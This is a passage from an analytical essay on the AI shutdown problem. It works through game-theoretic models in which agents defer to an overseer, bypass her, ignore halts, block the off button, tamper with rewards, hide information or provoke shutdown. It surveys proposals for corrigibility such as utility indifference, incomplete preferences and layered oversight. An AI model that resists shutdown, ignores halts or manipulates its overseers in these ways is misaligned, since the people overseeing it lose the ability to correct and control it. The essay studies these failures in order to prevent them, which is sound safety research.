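In the basic off-switch game, a rational overseer halts the agent only when the action is harmful. Here the overseer can't see the code, so a halt means only that the action looks harmful on average, given what the overseer knows.

This is clearer in a variant of the game, not in the paper, where the agent can ask the overseer, hear her answer and then do as it likes, as in the model of Milli and colleagues. If the code is legacy and she halts it, the agent can infer that she has version 1.0, where legacy code works, and run it. If she allows it, the agent can infer that she has version 2.0 and hold back. By doing the opposite of what she says about legacy code and following her on modern code, the agent earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest possible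 payoff.

### Better information can reduce waiting

One possible remedy is to give the overseer better information. Garber and colleagues prove that better information for either side never lowers the payoff of an optimal policy pair. But it can make the agent wait less.

The example adds a third version of the operating system, and all three are equally likely. The code is now type A or type B, again with equal probability.

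| Overseer's version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the overseer sees only the first digit, she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. Running the code is worth −0.75 on average across those two versions, so she halts it on both and allows it on 2.0. The agent does best by waiting every time, and the expected payoff is 1.

If she sees the full number, she halts on 1.0 and allows on 1.1, where the average payoff is now +0.5. This is right for type B code but wrong for type A, where she blocks a gain of 1 and allows a loss of 2. The agent therefore runs type A code without asking and asks her only about type B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, and the agent consults her half as often.

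The extra information would still be worth having if the designers required the agent to wait. By a new calculation, an agent that always waits earns 7/6 with the better-informed overseer. Bypassing her on type A code adds only another 1/6.

Making the agent less informed can also backfire. In another of the paper's examples, an agent decides whether to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, and only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert. If she is a novice, the fix is worth +2, +3 or +4 when there are few, some or many bugs. If she is an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or +2. An agent that can tell all three levels apart asks her when there are few or some bugs and acts alone only when there are many. An agent that can't tell some from many acts alone in both cases, because asking would make it miss the +2 for an expert with many bugs. It asks a third of the time instead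 of two thirds, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Garber and colleagues explain the pattern by looking at the states in which the action goes ahead. New information lets the pair act in new combinations of states, and the best of these may require more waiting or less. They leave open whether such cases are common in practice, so the examples show only that simple fixes can fail.

In an optimal policy pair, the overseer may learn something from the mere fact that the agent has asked. People often won't reason that way, and finding an optimal policy pair is computationally hard in general (the corresponding decision problem is NP-complete). Garber and colleagues therefore also consider an overseer who ignores what the agent's question implies. The effects described above still occur in the same examples, but giving her better information can now lower the payoff, which could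 give the agent a reason to keep her less informed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human plays optimally.

### When more communication means less deference

If the overseer can't see the code, the agent could tell her about it. Garber and colleagues add a round of messages, which carry no penalty, before anyone acts. A larger set of possible messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, since the players can ignore the extra ones. But a channel too narrow to carry everything can make the agent wait for the overseer less often.

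The table below follows their example, with one payoff changed from 2 to 3. The overseer's four observations are equally likely.

| Overseer sees | Agent sees case 1 (probability 1/4) | Case 2 (1/4) | Case 3 (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| B2 | −40 | +20 | −2 |
| B3 | −40 | −40 | +3 |
| B4 | +40 | +40 | +20 |

The best policy depends on how many different messages the agent can send:

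- With only one possible message, which tells her nothing, the agent always waits. The overseer can't distinguish the cases, so she allows the action only on B4, and the expected payoff is 7.5.
- With two messages, the agent uses them to tell her whether she faces case 1 or case 2, where a mistake loses 40. It has no message left for case 3, where little can go wrong, so it acts without asking. The payoff is 9.875, and the agent waits half the time.
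- With three messages, it can report every case. It always waits again, and the payoff is 10.375.

With the original payoff of 2, an agent with two messages could also do equally well by sending one for case 1 and the other for cases 2 and 3, and waiting every time. The paper's example therefore doesn't quite prove that waiting must fall, although the altered one does. Making cases 1 and 2 rarer and their payoffs correspondingly larger can bring the frequency of waiting arbitrarily close to zero.

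If the agent in the altered example had to wait every time, it would still earn 9.75 with two messages. A designer might reasonably accept this very small loss to keep a human in every decision.

Letting the overseer send messages can also make the agent consult her more often. In another example, allowing her to send one of two messages raises the share of cases in which the agent waits for her decision from 20% to 40%, because her message helps it recognise when that decision would be useful.

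### When full deference returns

The agent can always wait without loss in two situations. In one, the agent's observations add no information about the state beyond what the overseer has already observed. Garber and colleagues call such observations *redundant*. They can be redundant even if neither side knows the full state. The basic off-switch game is an example, since its overseer knows U and the agent has no private information.

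In the other situation, the agent can tell her everything it has seen. In the File Deletion Game, it can do this in one word, by naming the type of code. If it does so and waits, she makes the right choice every time and the payoff is 2, compared with 1.75 when the agent bypasses her. I think this is the best practical answer to the case for refusing. An agent that knows something its overseer doesn't should usually say so, and it needs a further reason to refuse, such as a lack of time or a fact too complicated to explain.

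But the result also holds in reverse. If the overseer can tell the agent everything she has seen, the agent never needs to wait for her. In the File Deletion Game, reporting the version number to the agent also gives a payoff of 2, so the payoff is the same whether the person decides with the agent's help or the agent decides with hers. A designer who wants a working off switch can let the person decide without lowering the payoff, but the reason for doing so has to come from outside the game.

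Later models go beyond a single round. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The off-switch game is the special case in which the human always oversees, except that the agent now asks because of the rewards it has learned rather than built-in doubt about her preferences. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the AI also decides at runtime whether to ask. Only the human knows what she wants, and the AI has private information about the quality of its proposals.

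### The belief may be the mistake

An agent that refuses a halt because it knows more relies on its own judgement that it does. In the File Deletion Game, that judgement is correct by assumption, since both sides know the payoffs and the probabilities.

Suppose instead that legacy code on version 2.0 destroys the wrong files and is worth −20, and that the overseer knows this but the agent still believes the figure is −1. The agent runs legacy code at once, expecting an average payoff of 1.75, but the actual average is −3 at best. If it had always waited, the overseer would have halted everything, for a payoff of 0. In this version of the game (again a new calculation), bypassing her is worse than always waiting when the true loss exceeds 8.

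If the agent wrongly believes that the overseer has nothing to add, it also skips the step at which she would have corrected its error. The calculation looks the same to the agent whether the figure is −1 or −20, and checking the arithmetic more carefully wouldn't help.

An agent can also be wrong about its human overseer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's result that an agent with a wrong prior about the human can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance. Milli and colleagues make the strongest formal case for disobedience, and they want agents eventually to decide intelligently which orders to follow. But they conclude from their simulations that, in the meantime, designers should make agents err towards obedience.

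This reply shows that the benefit of refusing depends on how often the agent is right when it believes it knows more. None of these proofs can establish how often that is for an actual system. The reply doesn't show that refusing is always wrong. In the original File Deletion Game, an agent that always waits gives up 0.75 on average, and a real overseer could lose far more by halting a job halfway through.

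### What a shared payoff leaves out

The File Deletion Game also assumes that the agent and the overseer want exactly the same thing. When the agent bypasses her, she can be sure that it did so for her benefit, and when it reports that the code is legacy, she has no reason to suspect a lie. If the agent's goal differed even slightly from hers, it could use its private information against her. She couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it had skipped the question because her answer would have been wrong or because it would have been inconvenient.

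The shared payoff may also leave out things the overseer values. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function closest to what a person acts to maximise may not capture all her preferences, so she may not want the policy that is optimal in the game. For example, she might care about being asked. The optimal agent bypasses her in half of all cases and gains 0.75 overall by doing so. If she values the control she loses in each bypass at more than 1.5, she is better off with an agent that always waits.

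## The case for acceptance that does not depend on the agent's estimates

An agent that always waits doesn't need to judge whether its overseer's answer is worth having. The main argument for building agents this way is that deference based on uncertainty fails when people most need an off switch. The company most needs to stop its storage agent when the agent has made a serious mistake, and that mistake may have left the agent with no doubts, or with doubts about the wrong question.

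### When the agent has learned all it can

As the limit of σ²/(2β) showed, an agent's incentive to wait for an error-prone overseer weakens as the agent learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has raised a more general version of this worry. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment and mathematics website Arbital, sets out the argument.

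Suppose an AI thinks three utility functions are equally likely to be right. It is pursuing the first when it sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It believes they know which function is right, so it rules out the first and gives the other two a probability of 50% each. No outcome is close to ideal for both. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue the right function, though less skilfully than the AI could.

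The values below are invented to show how the AI's options compare.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pursue one of the two remaining functions | 5 |
| Compromise between them | 5.5 |
| Shut down and leave the matter to people | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which function is right, then pursue it | 9 |

Without the last option, the AI would accept being shut down, even though it thinks people are less capable than it is. The last option is better because the AI benefits from people's knowledge and still does the work itself. It also gives the AI a reason to resist before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn.

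Preventing an AI from finding out which function is right would not give it a reason to accept shutdown. It has that reason only if people's behaviour follows the right function, and in that case it can learn from watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing about the right function, the AI averages over the doubt it can't resolve and acts like an agent with a fixed goal, with no reason to leave the choice to them.

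This does no harm if the AI ends up with the right goal, but the goals it initially considers possible may not include what people want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives the example of an AI that is sure it should fill the universe with paperclips and unsure only which colour people like best. Soares and colleagues gave a similar example in 2015 of an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being switched off by people who wanted it to stop drugging them.

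### A sign error that doubt doesn't correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error can have this effect. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent learns from a person's behaviour what she wants. Carey's games are abstract, so here the storage agent's files represent their states and actions.

Deleting some backups is worth +2 if they are junk and −50 if someone needs them, and the two cases are equally likely. Compressing them instead is worth +1 either way. The engineer knows whether anyone needs the backups and tells the agent which action to take. The agent assumes she makes a mistake less than 1% of the time.

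The agent's reward function has a 90% chance of being correct. Otherwise it contains a sign error that makes deleting needed files look worth +54 instead of −50. The agent doesn't know that such an error is possible.

The faulty agent is as unsure as the working one about whether anyone needs the files. But it values deletion at either 2 or 54, both above 1, so no order can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and the files are needed, the company loses 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, and by a new calculation that value is −1.05 at best.

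Carey then adds an off switch. After the agent has chosen deletion but before it deletes anything, the engineer can tell it to stop. Stopping is worth 0. The faulty agent ignores her because, as far as it can tell, deletion is good in both cases, so an order to stop can only be one of her rare mistakes.

Suppose instead that the designers hard-code the agent to obey a halt. The engineer always orders compression and halts the agent if it moves towards deletion. A working agent then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. If she gave the same orders to an agent that was free to ignore the halt, the average would be −1.5 (also a new calculation).

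Hard-coding works only while the agent can't avoid the point where it receives the order. In Carey's next game, another route to deletion bypasses that point. The faulty agent takes this route because it knows it would have to obey a halt, so the loss is again 50.

The check that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which an agent tests whether its model explains the overseer's first orders, doesn't solve the problem either. Carey describes an agent that mistakes two actions, one better and one worse, for a single action. The overseer always orders the better one. The agent predicts her orders perfectly and passes the check, but then always performs the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the agent ignores every later order to halt.

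Carey concludes that a halt should depend on as little of the system as possible. Ideally, a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, would override everything else. The rest of the agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if the agent's goals are wrong.

### The reply from the information view

A defender of the information view can answer that Arbital's AI is right to refuse shutdown if it has correctly learned what people want and expects to do better than they would, because halting it would make them worse off. On this view, the problem is the AI's starting beliefs, which designers should correct by including the right goal among the possibilities. The defender can add that an agent in a changing world never learns everything, so some doubt will remain. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as whether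 ignoring a mistaken halt is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey holds.

The defender is right about where the fault lies, but the fault is very hard to correct. Reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values would take far too much computation. Carey expects designers to rely on approximations, which would all have to be free of serious bugs and let the agent learn whatever turned out to matter. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down whenever an attentive human would want it to if four conditions hold, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the human has observed. This last condition fails in the File Deletion Game, because only the overseer can see the version number.

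Arbital adds that if designers knew how to write starting beliefs that would reliably lead to the right values, they could let the system learn and improve itself as fast as it liked. The off switch is there in case they have failed to do so. A hard-coded halt also needs some part of the system to work, but engineers can check a small module much more easily than an agent's whole model of human values. The information view remains persuasive for ordinary disagreements, when the agent's model is roughly right, but it is weakest as the basis for a last resort.

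### Making the agent indifferent to the button

One way to make an agent accept a halt is to ensure that it gains nothing by avoiding one. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The AI could respond by taking control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong asks what would happen if the AI were indifferent to being destroyed.

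Soares and colleagues study this idea in a model with three steps. The agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function, which may be wrong, and a second one that rewards shutting down. They want to combine them into an agent that meets five conditions:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent the press.
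- It doesn't try to cause the press.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down can easily violate the second or third condition. Suppose, for illustration, that the storage agent's normal task is worth 10 and an honest report gives a 50% chance of a halt. Hiding information lowers the task's value to 9 and the chance of a halt to 10%. Alarming the engineer also lowers the task's value to 9 but raises the chance of a halt to 90%. Each entry below is the agent's expected score.

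| Reward for shutting down | Report honestly | Hide information | Alarm the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | **27.9** |
| Adjusted to make the agent indifferent | **10** | 9 | 9 |

Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough reward makes the agent hide information, and a high enough one makes it provoke a halt. A reward of 10 works here, but the right figure changes whenever the agent's prospects do. They therefore adjust the reward for each possible first action. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives its normal utility. If somebody does, it receives its shutdown utility plus

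f = E[normal utility | no press] − E[shutdown utility | press]

The agent now expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. There is a proof that it shuts down when someone presses the button and that, before then, it won't give up any of its normal utility to make a press more or less likely. Until the press, it behaves as if it were sure that nobody would press the button.

That behaviour causes two problems. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey a shutdown command would slightly delay the project. The compensation f makes up for any loss the agent would suffer in the shutdown case. The agent therefore has no reason to accept even that delay, however much damage the machines might do after the agent is halted, which breaks the fourth condition.

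The other problem is that the agent can gain by arranging to be halted after bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its expected normal utility given no press is 10. The agent receives the same amount as compensation when the arm presses the button, so it builds the arm, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

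Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They are less hopeful about solving the problem with the machines, because the compensation itself causes it. They also assume that the programmers can define what counts as shutting down, which is difficult when, for example, the agent is operating a crane.

Carey tests a simpler version, which sets the compensation only when the agent reaches the point where someone can halt it. A faulty agent stays on the route with the button if avoiding the button means a tiny loss, but avoids it if doing so brings a tiny gain, for example because the button's parts are useful elsewhere. The company can then lose 50 again. Having the agent follow the overseer whenever it is indifferent would not work either. An agent kept exactly indifferent to shutdown would then defer whenever its actions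 could change the chance of a halt, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains simply why an ordinary utility function works poorly here. The company wants its storage agent to prefer freeing two terabytes to freeing one. It also wants the agent to use no resources to shift between being halted and either of those outcomes. If the agent can compare every pair of outcomes, it must rate a halt as exactly as good as freeing one terabyte and exactly as good as freeing two. It must then rate freeing one terabyte as exactly as good as freeing two, which contradicts the first requirement. The agent must therefore have *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes, it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

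The philosopher Elliot Thornley makes a similar point in one of three theorems on the shutdown problem. The theorems show that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even if they have to give something up to do so. More patient agents will give up more.

Thornley's solution is an agent with *preferences only between same-length trajectories*. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent prefers better work to worse work over the same number of steps, but has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one. Thornley proposes training agents to choose at random between trajectories of different lengths, hoping that they will then give up nothing to switch from one length to another.

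The agent should also satisfy *Timestep Dominance*, which requires that it never choose a timestep-dominated option. One option timestep-dominates another if it is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. The scores in the table follow an example by Thornley, and the probabilities are invented.

| Option | Score if shutdown comes early | Score if it comes late | Ordinary expected score |
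|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | **1.8** |

An ordinary agent blocks the button, because it will then probably run for longer. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately at each length, 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, and leaves the button alone. In 2025 Thornley extended the proposal by proving that an agent that meets the preference condition and some others maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. If it weights the two lengths equally, for example, leaving the button alone scores 2 and blocking it scores 1.

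One objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences may gain by forming preferences where it has none. Suppose the storage agent arranges to be halted in some cases where it would have freed one terabyte, and prevents an equal number of halts in cases where it can free two. The chance of a halt stays the same and the agent frees more storage, but it has manipulated the button. Thornley replies that this process, called *trammelling*, can add a preference where there was none but can't reverse an existing one. The agent already strictly prefers leaving the button alone whenever Timestep Dominance applies.

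This reply works only if resistance always uses up some time, energy or computation that the agent could have put into its work. Carey's button with useful parts is a counterexample. If blocking the button *adds* 0.1 to the score in the first step, blocking it scores 1.1 rather than 1, or 3.1 rather than 3, so Timestep Dominance favours blocking it. How often real agents could gain by removing a safeguard is an empirical question that the theorems can't settle.

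What counts as resistance can also be unclear. A comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a hypothetical AI that makes money for its owner by persuading the government to pay everyone who runs such an AI. Getting the payments is the job it was given, but they also give the owner a reason to keep it running.

### An agent whose only goal is to be shut down

Soares and colleagues regard a large reward for shutdown as a mistake because the agent may provoke people into halting it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the agent's *only* final goal. The designers put an obstacle between the agent and its off button, and remove it once the agent has done enough useful work. As a tripwire for a dangerous ability, they might lock the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the agent learns to hack, it opens the safe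 and shuts itself down before it uses the skill for anything else.

Goldstein and Robinson offer arguments for this design, not proofs or experiments. They think shutdown is easier to describe and reward in training than human flourishing. An agent that has shut down also can't keep taking precautions to make sure it succeeded, as it might with many other goals. For example, an agent told to make a thousand paperclips might keep making and counting more in case it had miscounted.

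If the agent can manipulate people, though, it may get shut down fastest by frightening or annoying them. Goldstein and Robinson accept this, but argue that the design fails safely. If an agent meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, people can turn it off and build a better version. The designers could also slow down the shutdown by cutting the agent's computing power until it can no longer do anything to speed up the process.

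The reply works if the agent provokes people with a disturbing picture, but it is much less reassuring if the quickest way to be switched off is to cause serious damage, which remains after the agent has gone. Goldstein and Robinson themselves warn that an agent that regarded all its copies as parts of itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived. The agent might also resist attempts to change its goal, in which case it would accept a halt but wouldn't be corrigible in the broader sense used by Soares and colleagues.

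### Ranking deference above the task

Designers can also leave the agent's task unchanged and give obedience priority over it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi first shows why a single reward is not enough. The agent maximises expected reward in a world it can only partly observe. It can switch itself off, for a reward of 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward so that every later step gives it more than twice the normal maximum. Its reward function also mistakenly gives positive scores to some catastrophes.

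As an invented example, suppose the normal maximum reward is 1 per step, tampering gives 3 per step, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Normal rewards then add up to at most 10, while tampering brings 27 from the next step onwards and switching off brings 0. Doubt about the state of the world doesn't give the agent a reason to accept being switched off, because tampering brings more reward whatever that state is.

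Nayebi replaces the single reward with five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. The task reward is bounded, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, where agents that maximize only the payoff sometimes bypass the overseer. Nayebi also bounds the probability of a safety violation in longer interactions, even if the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly.

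Suppose, using invented weights again, that the task is worth at most 1 and ignoring a halt loses 10. The storage agent then stops however sure it is that the backups are junk. But if it thinks there is only a 5% chance that a message is a genuine halt, ignoring the message has an expected penalty of 0.5, which a task worth more than that would outweigh. The agent can therefore no longer use its estimate of U to justify ignoring a halt, but it might still ignore one that it doubts is genuine.

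Soares and colleagues had already objected to adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that would otherwise gain by manipulating people has an incentive to look for forms of manipulation that the penalties don't cover. Nayebi's separate objectives make it much harder for the task to outweigh obedience, but the designers still have to define deference well enough that the agent can't satisfy the definition while defeating its purpose. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility.

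### Adding a layer that asks

The designs so far require control over the agent's goals, which a company using someone else's model may not have. *The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, leaves the existing agent unchanged and adds a layer that decides when to consult a person. After the agent proposes an action, the layer chooses whether to ask the human, and at the same time the human chooses whether to oversee. If the layer asks and the human oversees, she can approve the action, replace it or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

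Overman and Bayati's main theorem covers *Markov potential games*, in which any change in a player's own policy changes that player's expected reward by exactly as much as it changes a shared quantity called the potential. If the layer gains by asking less, the potential also rises. The human's expected reward is the potential plus a term that depends only on the layer's policy. The theorem needs an assumption about the burden of asking that in effect keeps this term from falling enough to cancel the gain. So if asking less benefits the layer, it can't harm the human.

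A second theorem applies when both sides share a reward that penalizes safety violations and using each other's time. One safe pair of policies requires the least oversight, and with that pair, neither side can gain by changing its own policy to another safe one. The guarantees hold only if the designers set up the rewards to meet the assumptions. A company might not meet the assumption about asking if it values being asked in itself, and not just for the better decisions that result.

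Overman and Bayati first tested the idea in a simulated grid where the existing agent's route crossed lava added after its training. The simulated human knew nothing about the agent's destination and, when consulted, chose at random among the moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask, and the human to oversee, only near the lava, and the agent reached its destination without touching it. The second test used simulated software tools and vague instructions that could lead, for example, to giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Two 30-billion-parameter language models learned the two roles separately, and safety violations fell.

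These results show that a system can learn when to ask, not that it will always accept a halt. If the layer doesn't ask, the human can't stop the action even if she is watching. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an agent to ask voluntarily. But a layer with badly set rewards could learn not to ask, and nothing else in the design would stop it. Carey's override module is meant for that situation.

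### Whose halt the agent accepts

On the information view, who presses the button matters because the agent learns more from a halt by a more reliable person. Under most of these designs, the agent ignores this difference. The indifferent agent of Soares and colleagues treats a press as just something it observes, so it shuts down for an intruder as readily as for the head of IT. It wouldn't delay its task even slightly to keep the intruder away from the button. Thornley's agent sees only that its trajectory has ended, so it treats a halt by the engineer, a halt by another AI system and a power cut the same way.

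With a shutdown-seeking agent, the person at the button has even more influence. The company gets the agent to work by controlling its access to shutdown, so an intruder with the same control could do the same. Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving each user their own shutdown command, which makes securing those commands very important.

Nayebi's highest-ranked objective could in principle specify whose halts the agent should accept, if the designers can say who has authority and the agent can recognise those who have it. The layer in *The Oversight Game* learns to consult whatever overseer it is connected to, if asking improves its reward. In the grid, the overseer was a program that chose safe moves at random, and in the tool tests it was another language model.

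## Whether deference survives when several agents share one overseer

The company probably runs other AI agents besides its storage agent. The same engineer might also watch one that closes unused servers and another that sends newsletters, with a stop button for each. Agrawal and colleagues, whose exact limit for a single agent appeared earlier, prove that even if every agent would wait for her when working alone, they might not all wait when working together.

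### The game with two agents

Each of two agents has its own action and the usual three options: act at once, wait, or switch itself off. They choose at the same time and can't communicate. The overseer knows what every outcome is worth but makes mistakes, and she decides for whichever agents have waited. If both have waited, she can allow both actions, either one alone, or neither. If agent 2 has acted and agent 1 is waiting, she can only choose whether to allow agent 1's action too. The chance that she picks an outcome worth v is proportional to exp(v/β), which extends the earlier model of an error-prone overseer to more than two options.

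Let u₁ be the value if only agent 1's action goes ahead, and u₂ the value if only agent 2's does. A *composition function* f(u₁, u₂) gives the value if both go ahead. The agents and the overseer all receive the same payoff, but the agents can hold different beliefs about u₁ and u₂, and each knows what the other believes.

An agent is *individually corrigible* if it would wait when the other agent has switched itself off, which is just the single-agent game. For the group to be corrigible, two things must hold:

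- Everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent gains by changing its own choice alone.
- In every pure equilibrium (one in which no agent randomises), each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off.

As in the single-agent game, waiting is never the worse choice if the overseer is perfectly rational, because it only gives her more outcomes to choose from. Deference can therefore fail in this game only if the overseer sometimes makes mistakes.

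### When the values of the actions add up

Deleting old backups and sending a newsletter have little to do with each other, so the value of doing both is roughly the sum of their separate values, u₁ + u₂. When values add like this, deference survives with several agents. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the group is then corrigible if and only if each agent is corrigible on its own.

The proof starts from the overseer's choice when both agents wait. Her four options have weights that factor into two parts:

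exp((u₁ + u₂)/β) + exp(u₁/β) + exp(u₂/β) + 1 = (exp(u₁/β) + 1) × (exp(u₂/β) + 1)

The chance that she allows both actions is therefore π(u₁) × π(u₂), where π is the probability that she would allow an action if there were only one agent. She chooses exactly as if she considered each request separately. When both agents wait, the expected payoff is E[π(u₁) · u₁] + E[π(u₂) · u₂].

The same separation holds for every other pair of choices, so each agent's choice contributes its own amount to the total:

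| Choice | Agent 1's contribution | Agent 2's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | E[u₁] | E[u₂] |
| Wait | E[π(u₁) · u₁] | E[π(u₂) · u₂] |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Agent 2's choice adds the same amount to all three of agent 1's options, so it can't change which of them is best. If waiting is best for agent 1 alone, it is also best in the group, and the same is true for agent 2. If both strictly prefer to wait when alone, the only pure equilibrium is for both to wait. The argument works for any beliefs with well-defined averages, even if the agents disagree, and it extends to any number of agents.

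### What one action adds to another

Many jobs interact, so that the effect of one agent's action depends on what another agent does. Suppose two storage agents are each about to delete a set of backups, and these two sets are all that is left on a server. If both are deleted, the company can also switch off the server and save extra money. But if the two sets are the only copies of the same legal records, deleting either one is harmless and deleting both loses the records.

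When agent 2 is going to act anyway, agent 1 should ask what its own action would add. Call this amount z:

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

If agent 1 switches itself off, the expected payoff is E[u₂]. If it acts, the payoff is E[u₂] + E[z]. If it waits, the overseer chooses between two outcomes that differ by z, so the payoff is E[u₂] + E[π(z) · z]. Subtracting E[u₂] from all three leaves the single-agent game with z in place of U. Agrawal and colleagues call this the *marginal contribution principle*. If the other agent acts, an agent is willing to wait exactly when it would wait in a single-agent game about z. With Gaussian beliefs, the limit found earlier applies to z, so the mean of z can be no further from zero than its variance divided by 2β.

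In the simplest example, doing both actions is worth a constant c more than the sum of their separate values, so f = u₁ + u₂ + c and z = u₁ + c. In the storage case, c would be the saving from switching off the server. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 waits when it is alone. If c = 0.15, the mean of z is 0.55, and the agent acts if the other agent is acting. If both agents are in this position, both acting is an equilibrium, even if they agree about everything.

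A negative c has the opposite effect. If deleting both copies of the records loses 1 (c = −1), the mean of z is −0.6, and an agent that knows the other copy will be deleted would switch itself off without asking. This counts as a failure to defer, but it is hard to object to.

If both agents strictly prefer waiting when values add, a small enough change to f can't reverse any of their comparisons. For example, an agent with a mean of 0.4 still waits when the other acts for any c between 0 and 0.1, and one with a mean of 0.1 still waits for any c between 0 and 0.4. Agrawal and colleagues' conclusion that the additive result is "knife-edge", and that even slight departures from additivity break it, is therefore too strong for any particular pair of agents. Additivity matters because it ensures that every pair of individually corrigible agents stays corrigible together, including those close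 to the limit. Agrawal and colleagues also report failures with weighted sums, maximums, minimums and several other functions, but leave most of those results to a longer version of the paper.

The paper sets aside jobs in which neither action is worth anything alone, such as a deletion that needs both agents to carry out their half. A footnote says that individually corrigible agents can't fail in this setting, but that doesn't seem to follow from the paper's definition. When the other agent is off, an agent's three options are all worth 0, so it counts as individually corrigible. But when the other agent acts, z is the value of the whole deletion. If both agents expect that value to be 2, with σ = 1 and β = 1, their estimate is far above the limit of 0.5, and both acting is an equilibrium. Requiring two AI agents to act together therefore doesn't guarantee that either will consult a person.

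### Two advertising campaigns

In the main example from Agrawal and colleagues, a firm has two possible advertising campaigns, with one agent in charge of each and a marketing manager who can stop both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so f = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign, with a mean of 0.48, and pessimistic about the other, with a mean of −0.48. All the standard deviations and the manager's error parameter β are 1.

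This is the published payoff table. Each cell gives the payoff that agent 1 expects, followed by the payoff that agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | **−0.10, 0.10** | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would wait if the other were off, since waiting yields 0.49 and acting yields 0.48. When both agents play, however, the only equilibrium is that both act, even if they can randomise. Switching off is always worse than waiting, so neither agent does it. Agent 1 then does better by acting, whether agent 2 acts (−0.10 against −0.18) or waits (0.41 against 0.39). Since agent 1 will act, agent 2 does better by acting too (0.10 against 0.03).

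If an agent waits, the manager can choose to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. She makes mistakes, so she might do that. If the agent launches its own campaign instead, the other one can get only part of the budget.

The marginal contribution principle gives the same answer when the other agent acts. For agent 1, z = 0.4(u₁ − u₂), with a mean of 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, a variance of 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 and a limit of 0.16. For agent 2, z = 0.6(u₂ − u₁), with a mean of 0.576, a variance of 0.72 and a limit of 0.36. Both means exceed their limits, so it is an equilibrium for both agents to act. The principle doesn't cover the case where the other agent waits, so the full table is needed to show that there is no other equilibrium.

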